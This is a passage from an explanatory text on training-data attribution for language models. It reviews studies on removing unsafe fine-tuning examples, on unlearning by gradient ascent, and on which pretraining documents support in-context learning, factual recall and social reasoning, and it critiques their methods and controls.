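Jiao and colleagues also ran a removal test. They mixed 97 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations, fine-tuned three models on the mixture, and used several methods to find the unsafe examples. For each method, they then removed the 30 examples it ranked highest and fine-tuned the models again. The table shows the percentage of answers that a language model judge gave the worst safety rating.

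| Training data | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 9.3 | 17.3 | 40.7 |
| Without any of the 97 unsafe examples | 4.7 | 11.3 | 32.0 |
| Without the top 30 by LESS | 5.3 | 10.0 | 22.7 |
| Without the top 30 by representation similarity | 8.7 | 12.7 | 29.3 |
| Without the top 30 by WildGuard, a safety classifier | 7.3 | 17.3 | 27.3 |

LESS had the best result for every model, which Jiao and colleagues take as support for attribution. But for the largest model, removing 30 examples seems to have worked better than removing all 97 unsafe ones. Perhaps LESS found ordinary conversations that also made the model less safe, but random variation is at least as likely an explanation. On another set of unsafe examples, removing the top 30 by representation similarity raised the same model's rate from 60 to 74 percent, although nearly all of those 30 must have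 been unsafe.

Averaging the figures over five rounds of generating answers doesn't account for differences between training runs. The comparison also lacks a control that removes 30 random examples. Without that control and several training seeds, the table is weak evidence for ranking the methods.

Representation similarity detected unsafe examples most accurately, but removing the examples chosen by LESS helped most. For the largest model, representation similarity separated the 97 unsafe examples from the rest almost perfectly, with an average precision of 0.99, compared with 0.50 for LESS. If the advantage of LESS in the removal test is real, some unsafe examples matter much more than others, and finding them is a different task from recognising unsafe text.

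### Unlearning as a cheap substitute for retraining

All these experiments are easier with small models and fine-tuning than with a large pretraining run. For a large model, a developer may prefer to make the finished model unlearn the evidence set. The simplest method is gradient ascent, in which each training step raises the loss on the evidence set instead of lowering it. Retraining on a corpus of 160 billion tokens means processing all of them again. Ten passes of gradient ascent over an evidence set of 10 million tokens would process 100 million, or 1,600 times fewer.

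But unlearning doesn't recreate a model that never saw the documents. In the toy corpus, retraining without the 6 moves the guess from 3 to 2. Unlearning the 6 by gradient ascent also lowers the guess, but the guess keeps falling past 2, because the gradient grows as the guess gets further from 6. Nothing in the procedure indicates when to stop at 2.

Unlearning too aggressively can destroy a language model's ability to write. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) used gradient ascent to make a model with 1.3 billion parameters unlearn copyrighted text about Harry Potter. Given a passage from the story, the model continued it by repeating the word "Harry". A model in this state would fail almost any test, so a low score on the task under study would not show that the unlearned documents had supported that task.

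Unlearning can affect a model well beyond the material it is supposed to forget, even when the output still looks normal. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) reports on classifiers trained to detect from a model's answers whether it has undergone unlearning. For one unlearning method, a classifier trained only on answers to general-knowledge questions unrelated to the unlearned material was more than 98 percent accurate on ordinary chat prompts. The unlearning had evidently changed how the models answered unrelated questions, though a detectable change isn't necessarily harmful.

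Unlearning can also make a set of documents look necessary when the rest of the corpus could easily have replaced it. Suppose a developer applies gradient ascent to 100 of the 1,000 documents that state the same fact. The model may well lose the fact, because a single set of parameters stores it, whichever documents it came from. Retraining without those 100 documents would leave the fact intact, because the model would still learn it from the other 900.

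The opposite error is also possible, because unlearning may suppress an answer without removing the knowledge behind it. Matlin and colleagues cite work in which models recovered suppressed behaviour from independent facts, and other work in which unlearning created gaps in neighbouring knowledge. They conclude that unlearning can screen candidate sets, but that testing them requires retraining or continued pretraining.

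Unlearning needs the same controls as removal when it is used for screening. A developer can apply the same number of ascent steps to the candidate set and to random and topic-matched sets, then compare the damage at an equal loss on unrelated text. She can then retrain without a few of the candidate sets, including some that unlearning ranked low, to see how well the two methods agree. If a full run takes too much compute, she can continue training from an earlier checkpoint with and without the set. This works best if the checkpoint predates the ability, because a later one may already have learned what the set would add.

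## What the evidence sets found so far contain

Removing or adding a set of documents can show that the set matters, but not what the documents have in common or why they help. Researchers have looked for common features in the training documents that influence several abilities, including learning from examples in a prompt, recalling facts and reasoning about people. The influential documents were often not the ones a reader would have picked.

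### Text that supports learning from examples

A language model can often learn a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, such as news headlines with their categories, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it is puzzling because pretraining text seldom looks like such a prompt. In *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, Han, Simig and colleagues (2023) searched for pretraining text that supports this ability in OPT-6.7B, a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters. They covered 2.5 million passages of 2,048 tokens each, about 3 percent of the corpus.

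They chose six classification tasks on which the model did much better with examples than without, and ran a separate search for each task:

1. They added up the gradients of the loss on 500 questions, each with solved examples in front of it. This sum points in the same direction as the mean query gradient.
2. They ranked the passages by the cosine between each passage's gradient and the sum, and kept the top 400.
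3. They trained the original model briefly on all the passages kept so far.
4. They recomputed the task's gradient with the updated model and searched again, for up to five rounds.

Recomputing the gradient serves the same purpose as rescoring in greedy search. Once the model has learned from the first 400 passages, the new gradient points towards what it has not yet learned. Each search took about a week on 32 GPUs and returned at most 2,000 passages.

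To test the passages, the researchers trained the original model on them once and compared it with models trained on equal numbers of random passages. The table shows accuracy with examples in the prompt. The figures for random passages are averages over five selections, with standard deviations.

| Task | Selected passages | Random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting spam messages | 64.7 | 46.6 ± 4.2 |
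| Sentiment of film reviews | 83.2 | 75.9 ± 1.6 |
| Coherence of short stories | 67.5 | 65.3 ± 1.5 |
| Topic of news items | 75.4 | 73.8 ± 0.4 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 66.7 | 66.0 ± 1.4 |
| Checking answers about tweets | 61.3 | 61.3 ± 0.8 |

Han and colleagues counted the first four as successes because the difference exceeds one standard deviation, which is a lenient standard. They also tried different numbers of rounds and reported the best result, which favours the selected passages. But the gains on spam and film reviews are unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the benefit also carried over to other tasks. Passages selected for news topics raised accuracy on spam to 59 percent, compared with 47 percent for random passages.

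Without examples in the prompt, the selected passages changed accuracy by between −2.1 and +1.0 points. The researchers conclude that the passages improve the model's ability to learn from examples rather than its knowledge of the task. This control is limited, because without examples the model scored only 47 and 56 percent on the two sentiment tasks, which is close to chance. If the model couldn't tell from the prompt what it was supposed to do, better knowledge of sentiment might not have raised its accuracy.

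The selected passages were no closer to the task in topic than random ones, and for film reviews they were further from it. This bears on a debate about how in-context learning works. If examples mainly cue a topic the model learned in training, the selected passages should be about that topic. The result better fits the other account, in which the model copies patterns from the examples and the topic shouldn't matter.

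The selected passages also contained more rare words, on all six tasks. And they benefited less from long context, which the researchers measured as the fall in a token's loss when the model sees more of the preceding text:

$$\text{gain} = \text{loss with short context} - \text{loss with long context}$$

The short context averaged 128 tokens and the long one 256, 512 or 1,024. The selected passages gained less from the longer context than random passages did, and the gap grew with its length. Han and colleagues suggest that such passages contain distracting material, so a model trained on them has to learn which earlier parts matter. A prompt with examples from several categories requires the same skill.

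That is plausible, but they call their analysis correlational and acknowledge that long context can also be unhelpful because it is irrelevant. A catalogue of unrelated products, for instance, would contain many rare words that long context does little to predict, but it would not teach a model to choose between relevant and irrelevant text. The method may also have made the comparison less precise, because it gave one score to each group of four passages, so some passages may have been selected because of others in their group.

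Later work has tested parts of this early result. Chang and colleagues tried the same kind of score, the cosine between uncorrected gradients, on facts instead of in-context learning. One training step on a high-scoring sentence raised the probability of the right answer by 0.65 percentage points on average, compared with 0.41 for BM25 and 0.90 for TrackStar. So the score finds influential text, though corrections improve it. Chen and colleagues' experiments on induction heads support the copying account, since data that strengthened those heads also improved the model's use of context. But they selected their data for its effect on the heads, so they didn't test whether rare words or difficult context matter.

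### Documents that influence a fact without stating it

TrackStar found documents that state the answer to a factual question less often than BM25 did, but its documents had more effect on the model's answers. When Chang and colleagues traced questions through C4, at least one of TrackStar's ten highest-ranked documents stated the answer for 51.5 percent of the questions, compared with 84.5 percent for BM25. (A language model judged whether a document stated the fact, and a manual check found error rates of 11 to 13 percent.) In a smaller experiment on Wikipedia, sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the fact's probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

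The next table gives examples of highly ranked documents that don't state the answer. The last column is an interpretation based partly on the categories the researchers propose.

| Question and the model's answer | Highly ranked document | What it may supply |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Disneyland named after? Walt Disney | A page saying that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw | The usual form of an answer |
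| Where did Alemayehu Shumye die? Addis Ababa | A comment on a song called "Addis Ababa Bete" by Alemayehu Eshete | A link between a first name and a city |
| What was Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language? Dutch | A page saying that he was born in Amsterdam | One step of an inference |
| Where was Cadillac founded? Detroit | An advertisement for a podcast about comics | Probably nothing |

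Partial matches were common. For facts whose two main names appear together in 100 to 1,000 documents, close to 40 percent of the top-ranked documents stated the fact, and another 40 percent matched at least part of one name. Across all questions, 62 percent of the top-ranked documents contained at least part of the answer. Such a document can make the model more likely to give that answer to any question. For rarer facts, the partial matches suggest the model was guessing from associations, such as those between names and nationalities.

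Some rankings were mistakes caused by how TrackStar scores documents. It adds up gradients over a whole document, so a phrase repeated many times can produce a high score. One page repeated a notice that an entry was available only in English and other languages. The page ranked third for the model's wrong answer that *Présent*, a French publication, is in English.

TrackStar's top documents may also differ from the ones the model originally learned the fact from. Documents that stated the fact were less common in the rankings when the fact appeared in 10,000 or more documents. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these facts early, which left only small gradients at the end of training. CATT uses log-odds to reduce the same problem. TrackStar's results therefore show which documents would still change the finished model's answer.

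In the evidence set for a whole test of factual questions, documents that supply the form of an answer could be even more prominent. A page about Gerlaw City may help with every question about what something is named after, while a page about Disneyland may help with only one. The set could then consist largely of text that answers none of the questions.

### Where a model learns about social situations

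Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, described groups of training documents instead of individual ones. They studied OLMo3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. They used classifiers to sort the web pages and scanned documents by topic (such as literature or health) and format (such as a news article or a discussion forum). They then sampled up to 10,000 documents from each of the 576 combinations of 24 topics and 24 formats, or 5.7 million in all.

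The researchers used TrackStar with a mean query gradient for each of four benchmarks. SocialIQA contains questions about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge contains science questions that need reasoning. The other two were the social-science and technical parts of MMLU, which mainly test knowledge. They averaged the scores in each bin, then standardised each benchmark's 576 averages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

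SocialIQA's scores correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with those of the other three benchmarks, which correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86 according to the text. (A figure caption gives 0.53 to 0.86, which fits the paper's summary statistic better.) The most helpful format for SocialIQA was customer support, followed by documentation and FAQs, while technical documentation was the most helpful for the other three. Literature and social life were helpful topics only for SocialIQA.

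Text classified as both literature and customer support dominates these results. This bin scored +16.0 for SocialIQA, −1.9 for ARC-Challenge, −5.8 for technical MMLU and −7.3 for social-science MMLU. The squares of a benchmark's 576 standardised scores add up to 576, and this bin contributes 256 of that for SocialIQA, or 44 percent. Leaving it out would raise SocialIQA's correlations with the other benchmarks to about 0.35 to 0.37 (calculated from the published figures). SocialIQA would still be the outlier, but by a smaller margin.

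A second finding depends even more on the extreme bin. Matlin and colleagues report that social and technical tasks differ more in their sources when they test reasoning than when they test knowledge. Their evidence is the largest difference between topic averages, which is 0.91 for the two reasoning benchmarks (for literature) and 0.63 for the two knowledge benchmarks. Without the extreme bin, and with the other scores unchanged, the difference for literature would be about 0.2. The largest difference for reasoning would then be 0.67 (for travel), only slightly more than the 0.63 for knowledge.

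The sample gives most bins equal numbers of documents, although the largest bin in the corpus has more than 100,000 times as many as the smallest. The scores therefore indicate where an average document helps most, not which regions contributed most in total. The classifiers' categories were designed for web pages, so collections of code, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia were left out. Those are obvious places to look for technical abilities, so the comparison is more informative about social reasoning than about technical reasoning.

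The researchers then tested the rankings by making the model unlearn the 200 most influential documents on each topic and, separately, 1,000 random documents on the same topic, with three seeds each (HCAI-Lab, *Capabilibara*, 2026, the study's data page). *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the study, gives the median extra loss of accuracy from unlearning the influential documents.

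| Benchmark | Extra loss, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, technical subjects | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The SocialIQA result is fairly convincing, since 200 chosen documents did more damage than 1,000 random ones. The rankings failed this test for ARC-Challenge, and the results for MMLU were too small to establish much. Even for SocialIQA, the test is better evidence for the ranking than for any description of what the influential documents contain, because the random documents matched the influential ones in topic but not necessarily in format, length or vocabulary.

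### From a shared pattern to an explanation

Matlin and colleagues describe the contents of the extreme bin as short, dialogue-rich questions and answers from book clubs, although the bin's name suggests complaints to a bookshop. Its documents average 245 words and often use "I" and "you". The model may have learned about people from these conversations about fiction, but the bin's score could also have several other causes, and testing each one would require a different comparison.

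| Possible reason for the influence | Text to compare with the book-club pages |
|---|---|
| Topic: the text discusses fictional characters | Essays about novels, without any dialogue |
| Format: it consists of questions and replies | Questions and replies about car repair |
| Source: a few websites wrote most of it | Similar discussions from other websites |
| Common words: it is full of personal pronouns | Diaries and personal letters |
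| Length: the documents are short | Short documents of other kinds |

A developer could test whether format or topic matters more by retraining the model twice, replacing the book-club pages once with exchanges about car repair and once with essays about novels. If the exchanges preserve the model's score on SocialIQA and the essays don't, the format matters more. SocialIQA consists of short passages with questions, so the pages might help with the form of the test rather than with social reasoning.

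In the study, creative writing had almost no average effect on SocialIQA, so stories in general aren't enough. In the later account of the study, only half of the 20 highest-scoring bins for SocialIQA were conversational and the other half consisted of long, explanatory text such as manuals, so conversation isn't the whole explanation either.

In their position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin and colleagues argue that readable labels in general are only hypotheses. Classifiers and text-similarity measures group documents by distinctions that people find natural, but the model under study may not represent those distinctions.

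### Five kinds of claim

The position paper distinguishes five claims that people often conflate when they describe influential data. The table applies them to Han and colleagues' study of in-context learning.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence from the in-context learning study |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution: these documents influenced the result | An attribution estimate for a stated target and a stated change to the data | Gradient similarity, for extra training of the finished model |
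| Explanation: this property is why they did | Inspection of the documents, and a comparison of rival explanations | Differences in rare words and use of context, with rivals still open |
| Prediction: the relationship holds in new cases | Correct predictions about data or outcomes not used to find it | Gains on some tasks that the search hadn't used |
| Intervention: changing the data has this effect | A controlled comparison that also measures other abilities | Further training, with random text and prompts without examples as controls |
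| Mechanism: the data shapes the model's computation in this way | A separately tested account linking data, internal representations and behaviour | None |

The evidence for intervention is the strongest, although it covers only extra training and few other abilities. It doesn't confirm the explanation, because the selected passages could have produced the same accuracy figures for a reason unrelated to rare words or difficult context. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for contribution concerns only the finished model, so the model may have first acquired the ability from other passages.

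The evidence for prediction is also limited. Passages chosen for one task helped with others, but Han and colleagues did not test whether new passages chosen by their share of rare words would help too. They propose such experiments as future work.

Matlin and colleagues don't treat the five claims as steps that researchers must take in order. A developer can find that a change to the data works before anyone understands why, and understanding the mechanism doesn't show which data to use next.

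### Whether cheaper methods would do as well

A developer who only wants better training data may not need attribution. She could instead train small models on different data mixtures, filter text by how well an existing model predicts it, or use a classifier that recognises educational writing. The position paper acknowledges that such methods may be enough. It also acknowledges that influence estimates depend on the choice of queries and contain approximation errors. The case against using attribution for this purpose is stronger because BM25 matched gradient similarity in the pretraining comparison by Jiao and colleagues.

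Matlin and colleagues reply that attribution is most useful for discovering reusable criteria. A ranking of documents applies to the run it was computed for, but if it reveals a property that makes documents useful, developers can look for that property in any corpus without computing influence again. Matlin and colleagues expect attribution to be worth computing where a broad category mixes helpful and harmful documents, or where rival explanations would lead to different choices of data.

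The paper reports no experiments, so for now this is an argument about what attribution could do. It proposes a test in which researchers would use attribution to find a criterion in one corpus, apply it to a separate corpus, and compare it with selection methods that need less compute. Those methods would get the same total compute, including the compute used to find the criterion, and could use the difference to train on more data or try other mixtures. If criteria found by attribution didn't do better under those conditions, the paper's position would be wrong.

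The rare-word finding would be a good way to test whether attribution is worth the compute. Finding it took about a week on 32 GPUs for each task, but counting rare words in a new corpus takes almost no compute. Attribution would have been worth it if text chosen by that count improved in-context learning more than the same total compute spent on a less compute-intensive method.
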